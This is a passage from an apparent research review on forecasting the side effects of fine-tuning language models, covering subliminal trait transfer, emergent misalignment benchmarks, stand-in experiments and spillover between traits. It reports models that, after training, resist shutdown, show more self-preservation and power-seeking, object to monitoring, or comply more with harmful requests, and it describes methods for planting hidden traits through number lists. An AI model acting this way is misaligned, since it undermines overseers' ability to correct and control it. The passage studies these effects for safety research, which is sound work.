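The student's misalignment depended on which model supplied the probabilities, and changing the writer made little difference. The subject matter of the prompts also affected how much misalignment passed on. Llama students fine-tuned on filtered answers from misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time when the prompts covered a broad range of everyday topics and 25.6% when they were maths problems, compared with 6.7% for the untrained model. The maths result is closer to the number experiments, because everyday advice can be subtly bad in ways that a filter misses. Some of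 the rise from 6.7% could also be due to drift.

Askin and colleagues also found transfer when the teacher wrote none of the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only assigns a probability to each token. Training Llama this way on the everyday prompts led it to give misaligned answers 67.2% of the time. In a test on another model, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update didn't reduce the effect, even though someone inspecting the remaining text would have seen only the student's own harmless answers.

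### Conditions in language models

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, because in their experiments it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on LoRA's rank, which limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. Before training, Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

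The system prompt mattered just as much. A Qwen student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves up to 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only about 1% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt.

Calling subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank training is too strong in general, since the students in the digit experiments train all their weights. The claim is more plausible for language models, and Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. But Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish its method, so we can't tell whether it was low-rank.

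Whether traits transfer also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent on small batches did not transfer traits, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. The Adam optimizer, which rescales the update for each weight, did transfer them. Someone who knew only the theorem might have expected plain gradient descent to work best, since the proof assumes it.

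The size of the effect varies even between experiments on the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and Liu and colleagues saw a clear rise only for owls. Hadley and Gultepe, who used 30,000 examples and tuned the training settings, reported rates of almost 100% for animals favoured by prompted teachers.

The effect doesn't require a teacher. In preliminary work, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) started from uniformly random numbers and estimated how much each one would push a model towards a chosen animal. A fresh copy of the model was then trained on the same lists, with selected numbers excluded from the training objective, and its stated favourite animal changed. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between seeds of the same training recipe. A forecaster who checked where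 the lists came from would find a random number generator, which has no trait for the theorem to apply to.

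## Asking language models to forecast the result of training

Cloud and colleagues asked language models to inspect a teacher model's data, and the models couldn't identify the trait the teacher passed on. But that data was lists of numbers, which are harder to read than most training sets. A language model that could forecast the effects of ordinary data would be a convenient reference predictor, because researchers could run it on thousands of datasets and get a probability for each.

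In September 2026 Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions for testing such forecasts. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will cause one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy.

### The questions

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers with one deliberate flaw in one field. In the finance set, for example, the assistant states uncertain forecasts as fact, and in the coding set it gives worse help than it could. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that had the flaw but would probably get past a safety reviewer. Six more datasets consist of harmless questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy. The remaining 16 come from two real collections of training conversations. In ten of these, flawed examples make up 10% to 50% of the rows.

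A failure mode counts as having emerged if the rise in misaligned answers is statistically significant and exceeds the threshold τ = μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rise when the same model is fine-tuned on harmless data. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of deceptive answers by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is then 0.8 points, so a rise of 0.6 points doesn't count even if it is statistically significant.

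For very stable models the threshold is close to zero, so some tiny rises count. Chen and colleagues checked that these cases don't drive their results. They estimated that about 6% of the positive labels would change if they sampled the answers again. That estimate leaves out the variation between training runs, which could change more labels.

The test simulates a developer's situation with a new model. Chen and colleagues set aside the five strongest target models and nine of the datasets. They built their own forecasters using the 12 weaker models and most of the other datasets. Each of the 426 test cases pairs a strong model with an unseen dataset, and the failure emerged in 95 cases (22%).

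### How well prompted models ranked the cases

Chen and colleagues asked 17 leading language models for a probability in each case, giving each model 100 training rows and the background information described earlier. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the resampled test set, where half the cases were positive, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

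A larger sample of the data didn't help. On a subset of the cases, the Brier scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 were best with 100 rows and slightly worse with 200 or 350. The models' errors therefore seem to come more from misjudging what the rows will do to another model than from missing the important rows.

Fine-tuning on the outcomes of earlier cases helped somewhat, as it did for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that predicted research outcomes. It raised the AUROC of an open model called Inkling from 0.553, before any training on the task, to 0.682. Fine-tuning Inkling on its own written reasoning gave only 0.542, but that comparison is unfair because the reasoning examples made the failure appear to emerge about half as often as it did. Chen and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in a reasonably accurate forecast, and Inkling produced such reasoning for 87% of the cases where the failure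 did not emerge but only 34% of those where it did.

### Four signals and a regression

The most accurate method, which Chen and colleagues call the decomposed forecaster, breaks the question into parts. An auditor, here GPT-5 with tools for searching the dataset, writes a report of up to 200 words on any bad habits in the answers and how common they are. It knows neither the target model nor the failure mode in question. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads this report and some of the rows. For each failure mode, it rates from 0 to 100 how coherent and deliberate the bad behaviour looks. The method then uses four numbers:

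- α, the base rate, is how often this failure mode emerged in the training cases.
- γ is the coherence rating for this failure mode, averaged over five readings.
- B is the highest coherence rating that the dataset received for any failure mode.
- b is how often the target model picks the misaligned option before training.

B builds on the finding that training a model on data with one consistent bad trait can make it worse in many other ways. Across datasets, B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

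A logistic regression fitted to the training cases turns these numbers into a probability q:

log(q / (1 − q)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

The logarithm is natural, and each signal is measured in standard deviations above its average in the training cases. When all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%, and an emergence would have a surprisal of 3.0 bits. If α, γ and B are each one standard deviation above average, the right-hand side is 0.89, so the forecast is 71% and the surprisal of an emergence would be 0.5 bits.

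The negative weight on γ is a side effect of including both γ and B in the regression, since the two signals are nearly identical (their correlation is 0.97). It is not evidence that a more coherent push towards a failure makes that failure less likely. When Chen and colleagues refitted the regression without γ, the accuracy hardly changed.

The base rate alone reaches an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the prompted models. But a failure mode's base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer decide which dataset is likely to make a model deceptive. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, the base rate scored 0.500 and the four signals together scored 0.792.

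The method uses much less information about the model than about the data. Only b depends on the target model, and it contributes little. For a given dataset, reading the data did not improve the ranking of cases, because the data can't show which model will be more susceptible. Chen and colleagues describe their method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. They also found that up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular pairings of model and dataset, although this figure includes noise in the labels.

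### How much error the best forecast removes

The decomposed forecaster has an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always answering 0.22. The share of the constant forecast's error that a forecaster removes is

1 − (its Brier score / 0.17).

The table uses the unrounded value of the constant forecast's score, 0.173.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Error removed |
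|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.22 | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0% |
| Inkling, not fine-tuned | 0.553 | 0.190 | −10% |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| Regression on α and b only | 0.736 | 0.148 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |

The best method therefore removes a little over a fifth of the constant forecast's error. The constant forecast benefits slightly from using the test set's own base rate, but the rate in the training cases, 24.6%, would have done almost as well. The forecaster ranks cases fairly well, which is why an AUROC of 0.8 sounds more impressive than the reduction in error, but it can seldom be confident about any one case.

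GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when Chen and colleagues put the four signals in its prompt. It then ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its Brier score, which also depends on the size of the probabilities, was worse than the constant forecast's. For example, if 40% of a group of cases turn out positive, forecasting 0.8 for each case gives an average squared error of 0.40, while forecasting 0.4 gives 0.24.

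The regression does better partly because it was fitted to thousands of labelled cases, which show how often failures emerge. The prompted models had the emergence rule in words but not the numerical threshold, because calculating it takes six training runs on the target model. Their ranking is already good, so rescaling their probabilities to match past outcomes might correct much of the problem.

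The decomposed forecaster's AUROC had a median of 0.82 over 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, though it ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so the result doesn't depend on one favorable test set. More training cases would probably not help much, because accuracy stopped improving at about 1,000.

### What a weak forecaster's surprise is worth

If a model can't rank outcomes, we learn little about a particular result from its surprisal under that model. Suppose a forecaster gives a failure a probability of 0.05 in half the cases and 0.40 in the other half, but the failure emerges in 22% of each half. When it emerges, its surprisal is 4.3 bits in the first half and 1.3 bits in the second, even though it was no harder to predict in the first. The 3-bit difference comes entirely from how the forecaster happened to divide the cases.

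The prompted models in AlignmentForecastBench are close to this situation. A leading model's failure to predict an effect of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the effect was surprising, unless the model usually predicts such effects. A correct prediction is also weak evidence that the effect was unsurprising. Surprisal relative to the decomposed forecaster is more informative, because that forecaster gives higher probabilities to cases that turn out positive, and its probabilities roughly match the observed frequencies.

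Language models look much more capable in Ye and colleagues' study, where the forecaster picks one of eight behaviours. In 86% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a behaviour that the dataset produced, compared with 63% for the machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing. But every dataset in the study produced at least one of the eight behaviours, so the forecaster never had to judge whether a dataset would produce any of them. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist being shut down, so anyone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer too when it missed the intended behaviour.

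The stricter scoring removes this advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the intended behaviour in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers. The model can evidently learn something from the data that people miss. It may be better at matching a dataset to a behaviour than at judging how likely any change is, which would fit its poor results on AlignmentForecastBench. Bigger models weren't reliably better at this task either.

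Models also do well when part of the outcome is already visible. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. They measured skill as one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from repeating the last visible value. On loss curves, the best model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail. A loss curve usually continues a visible trend, whereas a forecaster given the first rows of a dataset of business advice has no measurements of deception to extrapolate.

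### Models forecasting their own training

Chen and colleagues tested whether models can forecast the result of their own training better than outsiders can, as they might because the training acts on their own weights. They used each target model as the forecaster and got an AUROC of 0.448, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 95 positive cases out of 426, the standard error is about 0.03, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. The target models are also weaker than the leading forecasters, and may have done badly because they are poor forecasters in general.

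Hunter and colleagues asked three models whether fine-tuning them on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. The models got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the three. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between the predicted direction and the measured change was 0.23.

The best evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves comes from an older paper, *Looking Inward* (2024). Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as whether their answer would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. The method failed when the answer was long, such as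 a story, and the skill didn't carry over to related tasks.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicting its own behaviour may work out its answer internally and then report a property of it. If so, this ability is of little use for forecasting training, because a model can't produce the answers it would give with weights it doesn't yet have. They also changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning and found that its predictions about itself changed to match, but the model made those predictions after the training.

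More recent work casts doubt on whether models know much about even their present behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models in the study. The largest models' descriptions of themselves weren't detectably more accurate than those of smaller ones.

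Models did, however, predict a rate of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. If the same bias affects forecasts of training, a model will underestimate how often training makes it worse. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before the fine-tuning.

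### Forecasters that have read the results

When a language model forecasts the insecure-code experiment today, a low surprisal could mean only that its training data included the result, because people have been writing about emergent misalignment online since February 2025. AlignmentForecastBench largely avoids this problem because Chen and colleagues ran the fine-tuning themselves, so the forecasters' training data contained no published outcomes.

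The forecasters may still have access to the general findings, and the decomposed forecaster is given some of them directly. The prompt for its second model includes research findings that broad misalignment is more likely when the data show a coherent bad character, competent rather than random bad behaviour, a general attitude and many bad examples. A developer who wants the best possible forecast should include this information. But we can't use a forecaster that has it to measure how surprising emergent misalignment was in January 2025, when nobody had these findings.

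Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that a model can avoid mentioning later events while its forecasts still benefit from knowing about them. The leak shows up in its Brier scores, even if there is no sign of it in its written reasoning.

A safer approach is to use a model whose training data end before the result appeared. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) follows this rule for questions about world events, and warns that the risk is greater for larger models because they memorize more. For the insecure-code experiment, the rule would exclude every model with training data from after February 2025. Older models are probably weaker forecasters, so their failure to predict the result may be weaker evidence that it was surprising.

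Researchers can also test for leaks. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) checked whether models recalled the results they were forecasting. The models recalled no results from the 39 papers in the study, but they recalled some from papers that the study left out because their results were already public. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a control group of 827 forecasting questions whose answers became known only after every model's training data ended.

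Generalization researchers could build a similar control by pairing each famous experiment with an unpublished one that seems equally odd. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the insecure-code result and 0.05 to the unpublished result, the surprisals are 0.7 and 4.3 bits. A gap in one pair could have many causes, but the same gap across many pairs would suggest that the model remembers the published results.

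Published results may also change the models that researchers train. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding documents about misaligned AI to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models made them more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. A later model could therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning data partly because its pretraining data included reports of the original fine-tuning experiment.

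### Multiple-choice answers and open conversation

AlignmentForecastBench tests forecasts of multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation. One reason is that GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the flawed training answers. In a sample question about sycophancy, the misaligned option begins with "Absolutely" and praises the user's instinct, just as typical answers in the sycophantic training set do. A model could learn to prefer that wording without becoming more sycophantic in other ways.

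Chen and colleagues encountered this gap when they used forecasts to clean training data. Their method forecasts each failure mode, then gives the forecasts and the reasons for them to a classifier, which removes rows that show the predicted behaviour. The method repeats this until no forecast is above the level for harmless data. In a test on data with known flaws, the classifier caught 2% of deliberately poor coding answers without the forecasts, or 9% with a more neutral prompt, and still only 21% with the forecasts.

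They then applied the method to 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and it removed 244. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested were less misaligned after training on the remaining conversations than on the full set. The differences were mostly tiny. For GPT-4.1, misaligned answers rose by an average of 1.17 percentage points with the filtered set, compared with 1.28 with the full set.

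Training on a smaller dataset might change a model less regardless of which rows are removed, so Chen and colleagues also tried removing 244 rows at random. For Qwen3.5-4B, removing rows chosen by forecast worked much better, with a rise of 0.92 points compared with 4.08 for random removal. For GPT-4.1, random removal worked better, with a rise of 0.73 points. They have no tested explanation for the reversal.

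To measure open behaviour, they used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the target and another rates, from 1 to 10, how concerning the target's behaviour is. Over 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the rows and 2.91 after training on the filtered rows. Filtering therefore lowered the score by 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a less complete set of audits that stopped after 10 turns instead of 30, the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

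Chen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster trained to judge whole datasets may pick out individual rows poorly, and that one trained on multiple-choice results may not transfer to conversation. Another likely reason is that UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove. When they made a tenth of the rows sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the misalignment measured by multiple choice by 26% in one model and 59% in another. Auditing models trained on such data would better test whether the benefit extends to open conversation.

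## Using a cheaper experiment as the predictor

Researchers can predict what a training run will do by running a cheaper experiment instead of asking a person or a language model. They can put training examples in the prompt, write a system prompt that asks for the trained behaviour, or fine-tune a different model on the same data. The model's behaviour in this experiment is the prediction, and the surprise is measured by how much the behaviour of the real fine-tuned model differs from it.

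We can estimate the surprisal of a gap between the stand-in's result and the actual result from how often earlier gaps were at least as large. The stand-in alone doesn't give this probability. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 5% of the time with examples in its prompt and 25% of the time after fine-tuning on the same data, a gap of 20 percentage points. The surprisal is 5.1 bits if 3 of 100 earlier comparisons had a gap at least that large, and 1.7 bits if 30 did.

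The gap between how a model behaves with data in its prompt and how it behaves after training on that data doesn't always match human surprise. The gap is large for the reversal curse, because models easily reverse facts in the prompt but often fail to reverse facts learned in training. Someone who reasons from the training objective would still expect that failure. Harmless facts about Hitler can change a model's persona in the prompt as well as in training, so the gap there may be small even though the result would surprise most people who read the data.

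### Spillover between 24 traits

In October 2026 Hunter and colleagues compared several stand-ins with real fine-tuning. They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, narcissism, concern for animals and willingness to take risks. They then strengthened one trait at a time and measured the effect on all the others. They used four methods:

- **System prompt:** an instruction to show the trait.
- **Examples in the prompt:** eight answers that show it.
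- **Supervised fine-tuning:** training on 50 such answers.
- **Reinforcement learning:** training with the judge's score for the trait as the reward.

Hunter and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B, leaving out system prompts for the base model and prompt examples for Nemotron.

Spillover is the change in trait B when training or prompting targets trait A. To calculate it, Hunter and colleagues first convert the judge's score s for each answer, from 0 to 100, to

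ℓ = ln[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)].

They average ℓ over the test prompts for trait B and divide by σ, the standard deviation of ℓ across those prompts in the original model and all the versions of it made with the same method. If z(B) is the result, the spillover is

S(A → B) = z(B) after strengthening A − z(B) before.

The conversion gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to ℓ, while a rise from 89 to 99 adds 2.14. If σ is 2, the spillovers are 0.20 and 1.07.

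Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the targeted trait moved by less than 0.2. In the successful runs, the average effect on other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the target.

### How well each stand-in predicted fine-tuning

The table shows the rank correlation ρ between each forecast and the measured spillover from supervised fine-tuning, across all pairs of different traits. The last column gives a rough average of the surprisal that each forecast removes,

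−½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

This formula is exact only for ordinary correlations between normally distributed quantities.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation | Surprisal removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Examples in the prompt, base Qwen | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| System prompt, same model | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Drift, the average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 | 0.30 |
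| Reinforcement learning, same model | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Symmetry, the effect of B on A | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned Qwen | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The best forecast removes only about half a bit of surprise per pair of traits, and it requires fine-tuning other models. This saves money when a 9-billion-parameter model is used to predict a 120-billion-parameter one, but not the reverse. Two of the three models are versions of the same Qwen model, which may make them easier to predict from each other.

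Results from Ye and colleagues also support using a small model in place of a larger one. They searched for datasets with surprising side effects using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of the datasets they found had the same effect on a Qwen model eight times as large. However, the search discarded datasets that didn't change the small model, so this figure doesn't measure how often a dataset affects a larger model but not a small one. A different model would also be a poor substitute in experiments on subliminal learning, which usually doesn't transfer between different base models.

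The system prompt predicted spillover no better than drift did, though it requires no training. Drift gives almost the same forecast whichever trait the training targets, so, like the base rate in AlignmentForecastBench, it doesn't help a developer choose between datasets. A stricter test would subtract drift from both the measured spillover and the system prompt's forecast, then check whether the remainders still correlate. Estimating drift requires many fine-tuning runs on the same model, so a system prompt may still be the best option for a developer who has no such runs.

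System prompts also failed to make either Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests, although fine-tuning on 50 examples did. So a developer couldn't use a system prompt to predict the side effects of training a model to comply with such requests.

Prompt examples worked far better on base Qwen than on the instruction-tuned version, possibly because a base model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees, while a model with further training tends to keep its usual character. In line with this, the eight examples failed to strengthen even the trait they targeted in six of 24 cases for the instruction-tuned model, compared with two for the base model.

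The spillover from reinforcement learning differed enough from that of supervised fine-tuning to need its own predictor. The best one was reinforcement learning on the other models, at 0.63. Hunter and colleagues consider this difference a problem for the persona selection model, which doesn't explain why two ways of training the same trait should have such different side effects. The two methods could favour different characters who share the trait, but the theory would then have to specify which ones.

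Because Hunter and colleagues ran each condition only once, some of the unexplained variation is noise. If two runs of the same condition correlate at r, a perfect forecast of the average result can correlate with a single run at only √r. We don't know r, but the fine-tuning results of different models correlated with each other at 0.69 on average, and repeated runs of one model should correlate at least that strongly. A perfect forecast could therefore reach at least √0.69, or 0.83, which leaves clear room to improve on 0.71.

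### Forecasts from theories and human personality

Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts after reading the trait definitions and test questions, without seeing any results. Hunter and colleagues tried ten versions of the instructions, some of which told Claude to assume a particular theory, such as that training shifts the assistant's persona or that it teaches only surface style. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly beat letting Claude use any method or its own intuition. Claude made one forecast for all three models, so it couldn't have predicted differences between them.

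In one version, Claude was asked to assume that traits go together in models as they do in people. Narcissistic people tend to score low on honesty and humility, for instance, so training a model to be narcissistic should make it less honest and humble. This forecast reached 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs of traits with the strongest human correlations. It depends partly on Claude's judgement, because Claude turned the human findings into numbers and filled in the pairs they didn't cover.

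Some of the predictor's errors were large. It predicted that training a model to be cooperative would make it kinder, but the training lowered agreeableness and concern for the user by 0.52 each. It also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. One explanation, proposed after the result, is that a cooperative model may be more willing to do whatever a user asks, including harming others.

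Human correlations are also symmetric by definition, but spillover between traits often isn't. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but training it to be narcissistic lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08, not the predicted 0.60. This asymmetry matters for safety testing because a developer might hope to train a model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits rise with it, and then avoid training those traits. Under supervised fine-tuning, the effect in one direction is almost useless for predicting the effect in the other, though it worked much better under reinforcement learning, where the correlation was 0.56.

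The clearest warning concerns models that claim to be sentient. Hunter and colleagues write that a model trained to make this claim "often becomes more power-seeking". They highlight a related trait, self-preservation, which rose by 1.10, the largest rise in a malevolent trait they found after training on a benign one. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result. Models fine-tuned to claim consciousness expressed sadness about being shut down, an aversion to monitoring and a desire for autonomy, although the training text mentioned none of these. The effect was strongest in GPT-4.1 and weaker in two open models. The direction of the effect isn't very surprising, since a character who claims to have feelings has an obvious reason to object to being shut down. But a developer who only wanted a more personable chatbot might not think to test for this effect.

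### What the prompt has to imitate

A substitute experiment can produce about as much bad behaviour as the original experiment, but in response to different questions. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were prompted with either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. On ordinary chatbot questions, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100 was 28 after fine-tuning, 50 with the instruction and 17 with the examples.

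The pattern across questions differed too. The average correlation between harmfulness and a question's distance from the training data, measured in the original model's representations, was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples. This isn't quite a fair test of prompting as a stand-in for fine-tuning, because the examples were evil answers to general questions rather than insecure code. But it does show that matching average harmfulness isn't enough to tell a developer which questions will get harmful answers.

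Whether prompting reproduces emergent misalignment also depends on how the prompt presents its examples. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice, either as example answers or as documents to consult. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% with documents and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with example answers. When they presented the financial advice as documents but asked the model to continue in the same style, the rate was 68%. Several other models showed no difference between example answers and documents. Claims about whether prompting reproduces the effect therefore have to specify the model and the exact format of the prompt.

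The match may also get worse with more data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages with known grammars. The two methods did equally well on out-of-distribution strings, and their inductive biases (the patterns they tend to prefer when several fit the data) were similar, but became less so as the models learned from more examples. Prompting may therefore predict the results of fine-tuning better when the dataset is small.

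Some substitute experiments imitate the training run more directly. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a description of the dataset with measurements from a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one Qwen model, this method predicted final performance better than extrapolating from the early part of the run. But it predicted task performance, and a short trial may not reveal side effects that appear late in training.

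Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict the effect of training on a dataset without doing the training. They average the untrained model's internal activity over the dataset, then add this average back in while the model answers test questions. For data that secretly promoted pandas, the method predicted that Qwen3-14B would name them 25.8% of the time, and the trained model did so 30.0% of the time. For data that promoted Ronald Reagan, it predicted 22.0%, but the result was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. They also tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, whereas a forecaster would have to choose the strength before seeing the trained model.

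### Training a model to imitate its own fine-tuning

If prompting is a poor imitation of fine-tuning, researchers can try to train a model to imitate it better. One group did this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one kind of data, such as bad career advice, and record its answers to questions of another kind, such as personal finance.
2. Put random examples of the career advice in the original model's prompt, followed by a finance question.
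3. Train the original model to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy gave.

After training on many such pairs, the model should be able to read examples from a new dataset and answer as it would have after fine-tuning on them. This training takes a lot of compute, but each later forecast requires only a prompt.

The researchers used 100 topics on which an assistant might give slightly evil advice. They trained the predictor on all 2,500 pairings of a training topic and a test topic drawn from 50 of these, and used the other 50 to test it on new pairings. A judge rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of the predictor's answers with those of answers from models that had actually been fine-tuned.

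With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, the method had a smaller typical error than ordinary prompting. It also beat two forecasts made from real fine-tuned answers, one that ignored which subject the model had trained on and one that ignored which subject the test covered. Beating these forecasts matters because a predictor could look accurate just by learning that some questions get worse answers than others.

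The half-billion-parameter predictor had a larger error than both of these forecasts. Its ratings were badly calibrated, but even by correlation it beat only the forecast that ignored the test subject. The choice of training subject made almost no difference to this small model's answers, so the predictor had very little to learn.

Even the positive result concerns generalization that people can predict, since someone who has seen bad career advice lead to bad financial advice will expect bad advice on other subjects too. The researchers therefore tested a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on questions about unrelated preferences and habits. The predictor did well again, but many of the links were still easy to guess. For example, a model trained to want a career as an artist also said it handled stress with creative activities.

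They then tried to reproduce results that people had failed to predict, including the German city names, the reversal curse and the adoption of historical personas. None of their models, which had at most 14 billion parameters, generalized in a way that a person couldn't have predicted, so they had nothing suitable to test the predictor on. They suspect the models were too small.

The predictor was still far off in one example from the city experiment. After fine-tuning on German names for Polish cities, a 4-billion-parameter model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an overly aggressive one. With ordinary prompting, it named Ukraine and Russia. The predictor, which had trained on unrelated kinds of data, named Belgium and Montenegro.

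This kind of training may also change the predictor's own behaviour, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the original model and using the trained model only to make forecasts about the original.

### Searching for the largest gap

The same group proposed choosing the predictor's training data by looking for the datasets where prompting and fine-tuning differ most. If F(D) is the model's behaviour after fine-tuning on dataset D, P(D) its behaviour with examples from D in the prompt, and d a measure of the difference between them, the search looks for the D that maximizes

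d(F(D), P(D)).

Researchers could then search for surprising cases. The predictor would practise on cases where prompting fails, instead of on hundreds where prompting already gives the right answer. The proposal is untested, and its main difficulty is that calculating F(D) requires the fine-tuning run that the stand-in was meant to replace.

Ye and colleagues have shown that a large search is feasible with small models and small datasets. They measured surprise by whether language models could predict the effect from the data, not by the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. In their main method, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turns each description into about 150 training examples. The researchers fine-tune the small Qwen model on these and give the description a fitness of

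b^0.8 × e^0.2.

Here e is the strength of the target behaviour after training, and b combines judges' ratings of how ordinary the data look and how unlikely the behaviour seems. A dataset with b = 0.95 and e = 0.2 scores 0.70, while a more suspicious one with b = 0.5 and a stronger effect, e = 0.9, scores 0.56. The search keeps the highest-scoring descriptions, and a language model edits them to produce the next generation. Forty generations for each of eight behaviours took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs.

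The search found surprising side effects in a model far smaller than the ones where the other group had found none. Small models can therefore generalize in ways people fail to predict, although many of the effects were modest and the search had selected datasets for that particular model.

Any search for extremes also picks up noise. Suppose 1,000 datasets have no real gap between prompting and fine-tuning, but random variation gives each measured gap a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest measured gap will still be about 6.5 points on average. Researchers therefore need to retrain on the selected datasets with new seeds. When Ye and colleagues did this for 540 datasets from an extended version of their collection, 66% met their stricter standard for the target behaviour again.

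A search can also exploit flaws in the measure of surprise. Ye and colleagues guarded against this by rescoring the candidates with stronger judges not used in the search. Of 9,119 candidates, 72% still showed the target behaviour according to the new judge. A search for large prompting gaps would need a different safeguard, because the gap is also large when a model ignores the examples in its prompt. Researchers could first test the model on questions like those in the training data, and count a gap on other questions only if the examples change its answers in this test.

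## Simple rules and internal measurements as predictors

Rules of thumb are the easiest predictors to use, because anyone can apply them without running a model. Measuring a model's internal activity takes more work, but many of these measurements still don't require the training run. A predictor can be good for one question and useless for another. For example, a developer who is about to train a model on bad medical advice may want to know whether the model will misbehave on other subjects, which prompts will get the worst answers, and what share of answers will be bad.

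### Three rules of thumb

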